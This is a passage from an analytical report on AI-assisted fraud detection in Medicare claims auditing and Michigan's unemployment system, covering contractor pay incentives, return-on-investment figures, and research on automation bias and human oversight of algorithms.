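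The working paper goes too far when it tries to derive an error rate from these cases. It notes that CMS ultimately collects about 20 per cent of the sums that contractors identify, and infers that the other 80 per cent were invalid. But a correct finding can also go uncollected, for example because the provider has closed or spent the money. HHS OIG, the inspector general of CMS's parent department, examined the difficulty of recovering overpayments in *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019), and recommended better coordination between the investigating contractors and the MACs to improve the MACs' chances of recovery. A low collection rate may therefore reflect slow administration as well as poor judgement. Having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of closed audits would give a much better estimate of how often the contractors were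 wrong.

Participants compared the ZPICs with the accountants who audit their financial statements, whom they described as supportive and "client oriented". This comparison also needs care, because providers hire those accountants and usually know when they are coming. A fraud investigator may have good reason to arrive unannounced, since a dishonest provider could alter its records. The complaints about clinical expertise and sampling are more serious because they concern whether the findings were correct.

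### A provider with every claim under review

In the third study, published in *Accounting Forum* in 2025, Akinyele, Baudot and colleagues followed a single provider in a region where about 40 per cent of people live in poverty. They combined interviews with observation, which let them follow the provider's disagreement with its contractor in more detail than a single interview could.

The contractor reviewed all of the provider's claims before payment. This meant Medicare didn't have to recover money it had already paid, but the provider had to keep treating patients while it assembled records and waited to be paid. The provider defended services outside the usual pattern as legitimate care that was good for its patients, while the contractor saw them as costs to reduce. The contractor was paid partly on performance, which may have encouraged this view.

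A human was involved in reviewing every claim. Reliance on the tool could still influence decisions and limit the care available to patients, particularly in combination with incentive-based contracts, according to a summary that Akinyele and colleagues wrote for practitioners. A study of one provider can show how such a dispute develops, but not how common it is. Koreff and Sutton also worked on all three studies, so the agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between three independent teams would be.

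### The theory of technology dominance

The researchers interpret the auditors' behaviour through the theory of technology dominance, which the accounting scholars Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed in 1998. The theory concerns professionals who use an "intelligent decision aid", or software that recommends an answer to a problem requiring judgement. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) describe three phases of the theory in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*. The first covers why people rely on such an aid.

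The first phase depends on experience. People with little experience tend to rely on the aid because they cannot do the task well alone. Experienced people are more likely to rely on it when the task is complex, when they know the aid well and when its reasoning resembles their own. For example, a nurse who has reviewed home-care files for twenty years may ignore a tool whose patient scoring she finds strange, but welcome one that follows the steps she would take.

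The second phase concerns the effect on decisions. An expert can treat the recommendation as a second opinion and reject it when it does not fit the facts, but a novice may be unable to tell when it is wrong, and so may make worse decisions with a sophisticated tool than an expert would. The working paper also cites research in which structured audit software increased novices' confidence in their own expertise. Reviewers who are less able to spot errors but more confident in their judgement would be a poor check on the software.

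In the third phase, reviewers lose skill after long use of the software. If it marks the relevant passages in every file, a nurse may stop reading the rest and gradually lose the habit of noticing contradictions. New reviewers may never acquire that habit. According to the theory, the whole profession's knowledge may also stop growing if its members no longer work through difficult cases themselves. In claims auditing, this could eventually harm the software too, because models trained on past cases depend on people to discover new kinds of fraud.

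The Medicare studies fit the second phase better than the third. A former police officer who never learned to interpret a therapist's notes cannot lose that skill. The studies did not measure any auditor's ability over time or compare the contractors' decisions with and without the software. Poor training alone might have produced many of the same mistakes.

In *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) examined how audit firms deal with these risks. The firms were prepared to control where staff used AI, train early-career auditors and match each tool to the auditor's skill. One challenge was that auditors lost both interest in mundane tasks and the expertise to do them. The study supports taking the third phase seriously, but it describes the firms' practices and does not show how much skill their auditors lost.

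### Did the system pay for itself?

CMS reported that the Fraud Prevention System returned several times its cost in each of four years. Koreff and colleagues recalculated the returns without projected savings, which are payments CMS expected to avoid. They counted software development and modelling, staff, and investigations as costs.

| Year | Return per dollar with projected savings | Return per dollar from actual savings only | Actual savings as a share of the total |
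|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $3.30 | $0.51 | 15 per cent |
| 2013 | $5.00 | $0.57 | 11 per cent |
| 2014 | $10.00 | $0.88 | 9 per cent |
| 2015 | $11.50 | $1.08 | 9 per cent |

The last column divides the third by the second. On actual savings alone, the system did not cover its costs until the fourth year.

Official figures broadly support the higher series for 2015. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment* states that the system helped to identify or prevent $654.8 million in inappropriate payments that year, and National Law Review reports that CMS claimed a return of $11.60 per dollar. Dividing the total by the researchers' $11.50 gives costs of about $57 million. If their lower figure is also right, actual savings were roughly $61 million and projected savings were more than $590 million. The lower series is the researchers' own calculation, but CMS did not hide the distinction.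 *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017) states that HHS OIG certified the actual savings, the projected savings and the return on investment.

There is a good case for counting prevented losses. If CMS stops a fraudulent clinic from billing, the main benefit is the money it will never have to pay. It may recover almost nothing of what it has already paid, because the owners have spent it. Counting only recoveries would make early action look worse than letting the fraud grow and collecting part of the proceeds. CMS also argued that the system's value in supporting investigations was hard to measure by the standards of a financial audit, and described its estimates as conservative. Shi's study of recovery audits independently supports counting prevented losses, since deterrence accounted for most of the savings she found.

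Savings are hard to estimate because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. If CMS removes an agency that bills $100,000 a month, it might project a saving of $1.2 million over the next year. That estimate may be about right if the agency invented its patients. If the patients are real and need care, they may move to another agency, and Medicare will pay much the same as before. If the agency was honest and the auditors were mistaken, a simple projection would still count the $1.2 million as a success.

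It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the results. CMS counted results from investigations that the system had supported as well as those it had started. In 2017 the inspector general found that CMS might not be able to trace savings to individual models, according to Health Data Management's *OIG*. Savings from one excellent model could therefore mask several useless ones, and CMS would not know which to repair or switch off.

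Government auditors had raised problems with measuring the system's effects from the beginning. GAO's *Medicare Fraud Prevention* (2012) told CMS to define measures of the system's effectiveness, since officials had not yet reviewed whether it helped prevent payment of fraudulent claims. In *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* (2014), the inspector general said the department could strengthen its savings data. The 2019 report returned to "adjusted" savings, the amounts that CMS could reasonably expect to prevent or recover. According to GovForum, it asked CMS to give contractors a uniform method for valuing cases they referred to law enforcement and to update the factor it used to adjust those values. Without a uniform method, two contractors could report different savings from identical cases.

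None of these figures measures how often the auditors' findings were right. The return could be $11.50 despite many wrongful demands if a few large frauds accounted for most of the savings, or $0.51 despite accurate auditing if the culprits had no money left.

### The current tools and contractors

UPICs replaced the ZPICs without bringing in any new firms, but the software has changed. By the mid-2010s CMS was designing a new version of its predictive analytics, and it now has the Fraud Defense Operations Center, where its staff review leads together. The centre suspended about $2 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in its first year, according to Guidehouse's *How CMS is using AI to stop healthcare fraud*.

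That is far more than CMS reported from suspensions under the older system. According to GAO, CMS suspended payments to 90 providers in fiscal year 2016 after investigations that the Fraud Prevention System had started or supported, with estimated savings of $6.7 million. The $2 billion is not directly comparable with that figure because it is not yet a saving. CMS may later have to release some of the suspended money.

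Guidehouse also reports that CMS is exploring "agentic" AI, software that can carry out a series of steps on its own, to recommend action against suspected fraud in real time. Investigators used the older system mainly to find where to look, then decided for themselves what to do. A reviewer who receives a recommendation to suspend a provider has a suggested answer before she has seen the evidence, so reviewers' experience and training matter more than they did for the ZPICs.

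## How do contractors' pay and savings targets affect judgement?

In the Medicare audits that providers complained about, CMS had both introduced new software and hired private contractors to act on its output, so harm that providers attributed to the algorithm may have come from the terms of the contracts. Two years before CMS started the Fraud Prevention System, the Congressional Research Service (2009) had already reported criticism that the fees paid to Medicare's RACs encouraged them to audit aggressively and deny claims.

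### A share of what the auditor recovers

Medicare's administrative contractors traditionally received a fixed annual budget for a defined set of tasks. Congress required CMS to pay the recovery audit contractors (RACs) a contingency fee instead, usually a percentage of each overpayment they recover, with no other administrative funding. The base fees ranged from 9 to 12.5 per cent for most claims and from 14 to 17.5 per cent for medical equipment, according to ICD10monitor (2017). RACs also earn the percentage on underpayments they return to providers, so they have some reason to look for those too.

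CMS gradually made it harder for RACs to keep fees for findings overturned on appeal. Under a 2005 contract that CapEdge reproduces, a RAC repaid its fee only if the provider won at the first level of appeal. AAPC's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals* (2010) explains that RACs that lost at a later level kept their fees until CMS extended repayment to every level. The federal rule for Medicaid's RACs, published by FindLaw, also requires repayment after a reversal at any level.

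CMS then tried to withhold the fee until the second level of appeal was over. A federal appeals court ruled against this in 2015 because it departed from customary commercial practice, according to the American Hospital Association (2015).

Contractors can also earn a small reward for accuracy. A RAC contract quoted by AAPC sets a target of fewer than 10 per cent of findings overturned at the first level of appeal, and raises the fee by 0.1 per cent for each percentage point below that. If this means 0.1 percentage points, a firm that recovers $100 million at a base fee of 15 per cent would earn $15 million, plus $100,000 for each point.

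The fee affects which claims a RAC examines as well as what it concludes. More than 95 per cent of paid claims with errors are for less than $500, according to a court declaration published by the American Hospital Association (2018). A 13 per cent fee on $500 is $65, which the declaration says is less than it costs a RAC to review the records and defend the finding. A RAC would therefore do better to have a nurse review an expensive hospital stay with a debatable diagnosis than a cheap claim with no records. Software tuned to maximise the firm's fees would also favour the hospital stay.

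### The case against contingent fees, and for them

Financial auditing rules restrict contingent fees because these fees give the auditor a stake in the conclusion. If an accountant earned more for reporting that a company's accounts were sound, investors would have little reason to trust her report. A RAC instead earns money by finding fault, which gives a provider just as much reason to doubt its impartiality.

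Contingent fees have advantages. The contractor bears the cost of a fruitless search, so the programme pays little when there is nothing to find. The fee rewards effort and gives the firm a reason to improve its software, because each wrongly flagged file takes up a reviewer's time and earns nothing. A provider can also appeal against a RAC's finding, whereas an investor usually has no such remedy against an accountant's opinion.

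In Shi's study, reviewers at firms on contingency fees found no error in more than half of the cases, so they did not simply uphold every flag. But these fees are much easier to justify for choosing cases than for judging them. Once a nurse has read a file, the firm has already paid for her time and can earn a fee only if she finds an error.

### What a reviewer gains by upholding a flag

Suppose a firm earns $1,000 when its reviewer upholds a flag on an $8,000 hospital stay, and nothing when she clears it. The reviewer personally takes the firm's gain or bears its loss. She is unsure whether the payment was improper. If she wrongly upholds the flag, there is a 40 per cent chance that the hospital will appeal and win. For simplicity, a correctly upheld flag is never overturned.

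Her expected gain from upholding depends on *q*, the probability that an appeal overturns the finding:

Expected gain = fee × (1 − *q*) − penalty × *q*

If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the payment was improper, *q* is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32.

| Chance that the payment was improper | Keeps the fee whatever happens | Repays the fee if overturned | Repays the fee and pays a $4,000 penalty if overturned |
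|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $1,000 | $680 | −$600 |
| 50 per cent | $1,000 | $800 | $0 |
| 80 per cent | $1,000 | $920 | $600 |

Clearing the case always earns her nothing. Repayment makes a doubtful finding less profitable, but upholding the flag still pays better than clearing it, even when she thinks the payment was probably proper. With the $4,000 penalty, she gains by upholding the flag only if she thinks the payment was more likely improper than proper.

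The right penalty depends heavily on how often providers appeal. If hospitals successfully appealed only 10 per cent of wrong findings, the penalty would have to be $19,000 to have the same effect. A penalty that large could ruin a small contractor after a few honest mistakes. If hospitals sometimes won appeals against correct findings too, reviewers might start approving payments they believed were improper.

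Real reviewers usually receive a salary, so the incentive affects them indirectly, through targets, bonuses or a supervisor who questions every cleared file. A firm could shield its reviewers by not tying their pay or promotion to recoveries.

### Performance pay for fraud investigators

The ZPICs' contracts are a less obvious case. Akinyele and colleagues obtained them through freedom of information requests and found that pay had three components, in similar proportions across the country. Part of the pay depended on performance. Under the contracts, CMS would evaluate the completeness and accuracy of the contractors' data analysis, investigations, medical reviews and audits, among other things.

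These criteria do not amount to a commission on recoveries. Under an accuracy measure, a reviewer could even benefit from clearing an honest provider, if CMS checks cleared cases as carefully as findings. But if CMS mainly checks whether findings are well documented, the contractor gains little from clearing anyone.

Savings targets can put pressure on a contractor even if its contract does not mention them. According to Akinyele and colleagues, CMS reported the Fraud Prevention System's returns to Congress, which used them to justify extending the approach to other programmes. An agency that must show a high return may prefer contractors that produce large savings, and a contractor hoping for another contract would know this. The researchers' study of one provider makes it plausible that such incentives steered the use of the algorithms towards cutting costs, but it cannot show how the same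 contractor would have behaved on a flat fee.

### WISeR, where vendors share the savings

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model uses AI and gives its contractors a direct financial interest in refusing payment. CMS started it on 1 January 2026 and plans to run it until the end of 2031. Its reviewers check services before Medicare pays for them, and often before patients receive them, rather than auditing past payments. The model is still useful evidence because its reviewers, like auditors, apply Medicare's payment rules to patients' records.

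Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists six companies, each covering one state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The services they review include epidural steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some neck and knee operations, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS excluded emergency services.

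A provider can request prior authorization, which is approval before treatment. If it treats the patient without asking, the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows software to approve a request on its own but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The provider can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. If it treats the patient anyway, the MAC denies the claim, and the provider can appeal.

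An anonymous engineer at one vendor told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that this conflicts with CMS's published rules, and that GAO concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The official documents are better evidence of who has authority, but they cannot show how carefully a clinician considers each refusal.

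CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025) sets out what a vendor earns for a refusal that stands:

Payment = average Medicare spending on the service × (1 − discount) × 25 per cent × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of claims for that service that the Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs) were already denying as medically unnecessary. If Medicare spends an average of $1,000 on a service and the discount is 3 per cent, the vendor can earn $242.50 for a denial, before the quality adjustment, and nothing for an approval.

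CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards against wrongful refusals. The vendor receives only one payment however many times a provider resubmits the same request, and it bears the cost of every review. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a vendor from the programme. The vendor loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, but if the provider gives up, it earns as much for a wrongful refusal as for a correct one.

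The quality adjustment is too small to solve this problem. Low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to CMS records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for them. Suppose a vendor correctly refuses 1,000 requests and earns $242,500. If it also wrongly refused another 200 and no one contested them, it would earn $261,900 even after the full 10 per cent cut. CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme.

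### What WISeR has done so far

The latest study, published in *JAMA* on 26 October 2026, compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent relative to their earlier levels. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that did not need approval. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

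Prior authorization can reduce spending without AI or the vendors' pay arrangements, so the fall in spending does not show that either made the difference. CMS reports that an earlier scheme for certain outpatient procedures helped to reduce Medicare's spending on them from $51 million between July and December 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. Medicare Administrative Contractors handle ordinary prior authorization requests, and CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews before payment, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

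Pay seems to explain only part of why contractors refuse requests. Humata and Virtix work under the same payment formula, but Humata told Think Global Health that it approved 88 per cent of Oklahoma's requests immediately, while Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. The gap must come from something else, such as their software, their staff or the requests they receive. According to Hanson, CMS told Virtix in March that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which is the opposite of what the formula rewards.

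In Texas, the approval rate was 62 per cent at first and 84 per cent after human review, according to Think Global Health's account of EFF's lawsuit. If those figures are right, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved at first. They used some discretion, even though their employer earned nothing from those approvals. The figures do not show whether the remaining refusals were correct.

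### Better ways to pay for judgement

A fixed fee removes the reward for upholding a flag, but it also removes the reward for searching hard. If the agency pays the contractor's costs instead, the contractor may earn as much from a slow review as from a quick one, or more. Either arrangement could still be better than a percentage fee for judging files, as long as the agency monitors how much work the contractor does.

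Pay for accuracy is better if the agency measures accuracy properly. Independent reviewers would need to re-examine a random sample of files, including cleared cases, without knowing the original decisions. Appeals are a poor measure because providers contest only some findings and never contest a decision in their favour. The RACs' accuracy bonus has this weakness. WISeR's audits are a better basis for payment, but a 10 per cent cut in payment is too small to offset what contractors gain from extra refusals.

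An agency could also reward correctly cleared cases. Suppose it re-examines every file and pays $200 for each correct decision, whether the reviewer upheld the flag or cleared it. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a payment was improper can expect $40 from upholding the flag and $160 from clearing it. She does best by choosing the conclusion she thinks more likely, however rarely providers appeal. Checking only a random sample would cost less and preserve the incentive if the agency raised the reward for each sampled file to compensate. The agency would have to choose which files to review itself, because a contractor could otherwise make easy money by flagging hundreds of providers whose payments were obviously proper.

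The most promising arrangement would be to pay one firm a percentage for finding suspicious claims and another a fixed fee, plus credit for accuracy, for judging them. This would preserve the incentive to search well without giving the reviewer a stake in the decision. The agency would need two contracts and would have to stop the first firm from pressuring the second.

### Separating the tool from the contract

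Comparing WISeR with ordinary Medicare review cannot show whether AI or pay caused a difference, because WISeR changed both. A fair test would randomly assign similar reviewers to four groups and give every group the same files. Two groups would see the tool's output and two would not. Within each pair, one group would receive flat pay and the other would earn more for upholding flags. Independent experts who did not know which group had made each decision would count the wrongful findings.

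Suppose reviewers on flat pay without the tool wrongly judge 5 per cent of proper payments to be improper. The tool alone raises this to 6 per cent, incentive pay alone raises it to 10 per cent, and the two together raise it to 20 per cent. Adding the separate effects of one and five percentage points to the original 5 per cent gives 11 per cent, so the other nine points would come from the combination. An agency could then reduce errors by replacing the software or changing the contract, and it could change the contract without waiting for a better algorithm.

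## Do human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a tool's mistakes, but they also overrule it when it is right. Suppose a tool advises on 100 claims and is right about 90. A nurse who always followed its advice would make 10 errors. If she corrected half of the tool's errors but wrongly overruled 10 of its correct answers, she would make 15. An office that took her overrides as a sign of careful review would not notice that they had made the results worse.

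The same nurse would help a lot with a less accurate tool. If only 50 of the 100 answers were correct, she would correct 25 errors and introduce about six, reducing the total from 50 to about 31.

An agency therefore needs to know how often its reviewers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Counting how often they agree with the tool is not enough, because a reviewer may have reached the same answer on her own, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Some researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice and again afterwards. If the answer is a sum of money, they can calculate how far the advice moved it:

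Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (tool's answer − first answer)

If a nurse first estimates an overpayment at $2,000, then sees the tool's estimate of $6,000 and settles on $5,000, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the tool's figure, giving its advice a weight of 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on whether the tool's estimate was closer to the truth than her first one.

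### How people misjudge advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. An auditor might miss an agency's forged signatures because the software flagged only the agency's growth rate. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. A nurse might refuse a payment because the software reported that the doctor's order was missing, although the order is on page 41 of the file. Earlier studies it reviews suggest that people defer to the system more when tasks are complex or they are under time pressure.

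Algorithm aversion often starts with a mistake that the user has seen. A nurse who saw a tool misread a faint signature last week might ignore its correct warning this week that an agency's notes for two patients are identical. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a system after it repeated a mistake, and other research in which giving people some control over a system's output made them more willing to use it.

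Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs. An investigator who distrusts small agencies in immigrant neighbourhoods might accept a high risk score for one of them but look for an innocent explanation when a famous hospital gets the same score.

Researchers tested whether people would follow a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants showed no automation bias, meaning they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second experiment, which also varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction made no significant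 difference. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they did not find this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more careful.

Selective adherence would be hard to see in an audit office's overall figures. Reviewers might override 20 per cent of flags overall, which seems reasonable, but 35 per cent for large hospitals and 5 per cent for small agencies. There may be a good reason for the gap, such as the tool working badly on hospitals, but the office would have to compare the groups to find out.

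### Auditors who discounted evidence from AI

The clearest evidence that auditors are averse to algorithms comes from audits of company accounts. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's figures when the evidence against those figures came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, describes a test of 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. Each played the lead auditor of an invented bank that seemed to have set aside too little for bad loans, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. All of them saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's own valuation specialists and others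 that it came from an AI system called Amadeus.

The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing its loans. In one version, its loan officers and analysts used their judgement, and in the other, the bank applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way. The table shows the average correction that auditors proposed.

| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
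|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Detailed market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

The auditors discounted the AI's evidence heavily only when the bank's method looked rigorous. The method was weaker than it looked, because the bank had used the two most favourable of three property price indices. Similarly, a claim reviewer impressed by a home-care agency's neat, complete notes might not take seriously a software warning that the notes for forty patients were nearly identical.

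The result is less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. When they included all 199 responses, the interaction (the extra discount for AI evidence when the bank used market data) was no longer statistically significant. Only 4 per cent of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so their reactions may differ from those of auditors who now use it daily.

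Two members of the original team, Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, have since studied auditors' reliance on algorithmic estimates. They found that how a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt affects how much people trust and rely on it (Gies College of Business, 2025). The way a supervisor introduces a new tool could therefore change how often reviewers override it.

### Are people and AI better together?

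Single experiments can give opposite results, so it helps to combine them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. They put the 370 resulting comparisons on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average results by the typical spread of results within the groups.

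People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). For the second comparison, *g* was −0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when she upholds or clears a flag.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, with a *g* of −0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns:

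| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent correct | 73 per cent correct | 69 per cent correct |
| Identifying birds | 81 per cent correct | 73 per cent correct | 90 per cent correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

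Most of these experiments predate the current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and found similar results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). Across the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

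AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the newer analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so errors may remain. The newer analysis closely agrees with the earlier one, which is reassuring because the two used almost entirely different studies. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular audit office.

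The comparison with AI alone matters less when an agency is not allowed to let software decide by itself. The agency can then ask whether its reviewers do better with the tool than without it, and in these experiments people did, on average. But an agency that justifies human review as a check on the tool is claiming that the reviewer improves on the tool's decisions. The experiments support that claim mainly where the reviewer is better at the task than the tool.

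### When the AI drafts the finding

Besides supplying a risk score, language models can assess the evidence and draft the report, which leaves a reviewer to edit an existing conclusion. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) tested this kind of help with 71 people who were auditing AI systems by trying to provoke harmful or faulty output. Each person worked both with and without a set of AI agents.

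The agents suggested new lines of attack, and with their help the participants explored more widely and made more successful attacks. Later in the process, the participants relied more on the agents, often accepting one agent's assessments of the output and another's draft reports with little change. This doesn't prove automation bias, since the assessments may have been right, but it suggests that the same person may use AI actively to search for problems and then passively to judge them. A claim auditor might likewise think hard about which records a language model should search, then sign its summary after a quick read.

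Medical coding is closer to the work of claim review. *MKE-Coder* (2025) describes a tool that recommends diagnosis codes for Chinese medical records and shows the evidence for each code. Its designers tested it in a simulation with 100 records. Less experienced coders used the tool, and coders with more than five years' experience determined the correct codes. The design lets coders accept a code without reading the rest of the record if the evidence fully supports it. The coders said that seeing the evidence made them trust the tool more.

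More trust is an improvement only if the codes are right. Suppose the tool recommends a code for sepsis and highlights an emergency department note that records the symptoms and the suspected diagnosis. The note seems to fully support the code, but a blood test two days later ruled sepsis out. A coder who stopped at the note would not see that result. Evidence chosen by the tool can help her check whether it misread a passage, but she would have to read the rest of the record to check whether it missed one.

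None of these experiments tested people who review health claims for overpayment. Most were also short, whereas a claim reviewer may use the same tool for years and slowly become more trusting or more suspicious of it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes experimental designs that would capture such changes.

### Michigan's fraud findings

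Michigan offers a comparison from a real programme, though one that paid unemployment benefits rather than health providers. In 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system that flagged suspected fraud and could also decide cases. It searched employers' and claimants' records for discrepancies, then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Claimants had ten days to reply, and many had no reason to check the mailbox. The system then sent a letter charging them with fraud. If they did not appeal within 30 days, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

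Because of a fault in importing data, the system often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, and University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

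The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, except those that claimants had already appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| | Decided by the computer | Referred by the computer to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
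| Share reversed | 85 per cent | 44 per cent |

The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had examined 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 85 per cent rate covers all the automatic findings in the completed review, so it is the better comparison with the investigators' 44 per cent.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so they could still owe money after a reversal. The agency had made the same mistake as a health auditor who treats a missing signature as deception.

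Human review may explain the difference between 85 and 44 per cent. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 people the system flagged had committed fraud. If the computer charged all 1,000, 85 per cent of its findings would be wrong. If investigators reviewed a similar group and charged the 150 guilty people and 118 innocent ones, 44 per cent of their findings would be wrong. They would have cleared 732 of the 850 innocent people.

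But the two groups may not have been similar. For example, the system might have referred cases in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire, and those files would have contained more information. If 560 of every 1,000 people referred to investigators had committed fraud, the investigators could have charged everyone and still been wrong only 44 per cent of the time. The review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so it does not show how many people investigators cleared. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the gap was due to the investigators.

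Partway through its review of fraud determinations, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 per cent. It made 72 per cent of those reversals because it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

Averaging could make an honest person look dishonest. A carpenter who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the eight in which he claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. During the review, the agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so it may have reversed some only because it lacked proof.

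Automation bias may not explain these errors. An investigator could have checked the computer's arithmetic, found it correct and still accused the carpenter, because averaging was the agency's practice. She could have caught the mistake only by questioning the averaging rule or obtaining his weekly pay records. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant during the review and learned something new. An earlier telephone call might have prevented some of the original findings.

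The agency remained unreliable after it ended automatic decisions. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed its decision in 41 per cent of the cases they heard. That figure covers more than fraud cases, and people are more likely to appeal against decisions they think are wrong. Even so, it is high given that staff were again making the fraud decisions.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

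The Michigan agency responded to the failure of its system partly by requiring trained staff to make every fraud decision. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such requirements can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by a machine, requiring that a person have discretion over the final decision, and requiring "meaningful" oversight.

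An organisation can easily satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each output without examining it. Allowing reviewers to override the algorithm goes further, but Green cites research in which people usually made decisions worse when they did so. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for instance, often rejected a risk tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people than the tool recommended. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

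Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually expect the reviewer to understand the tool and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that this approach also fails. In some experiments, explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

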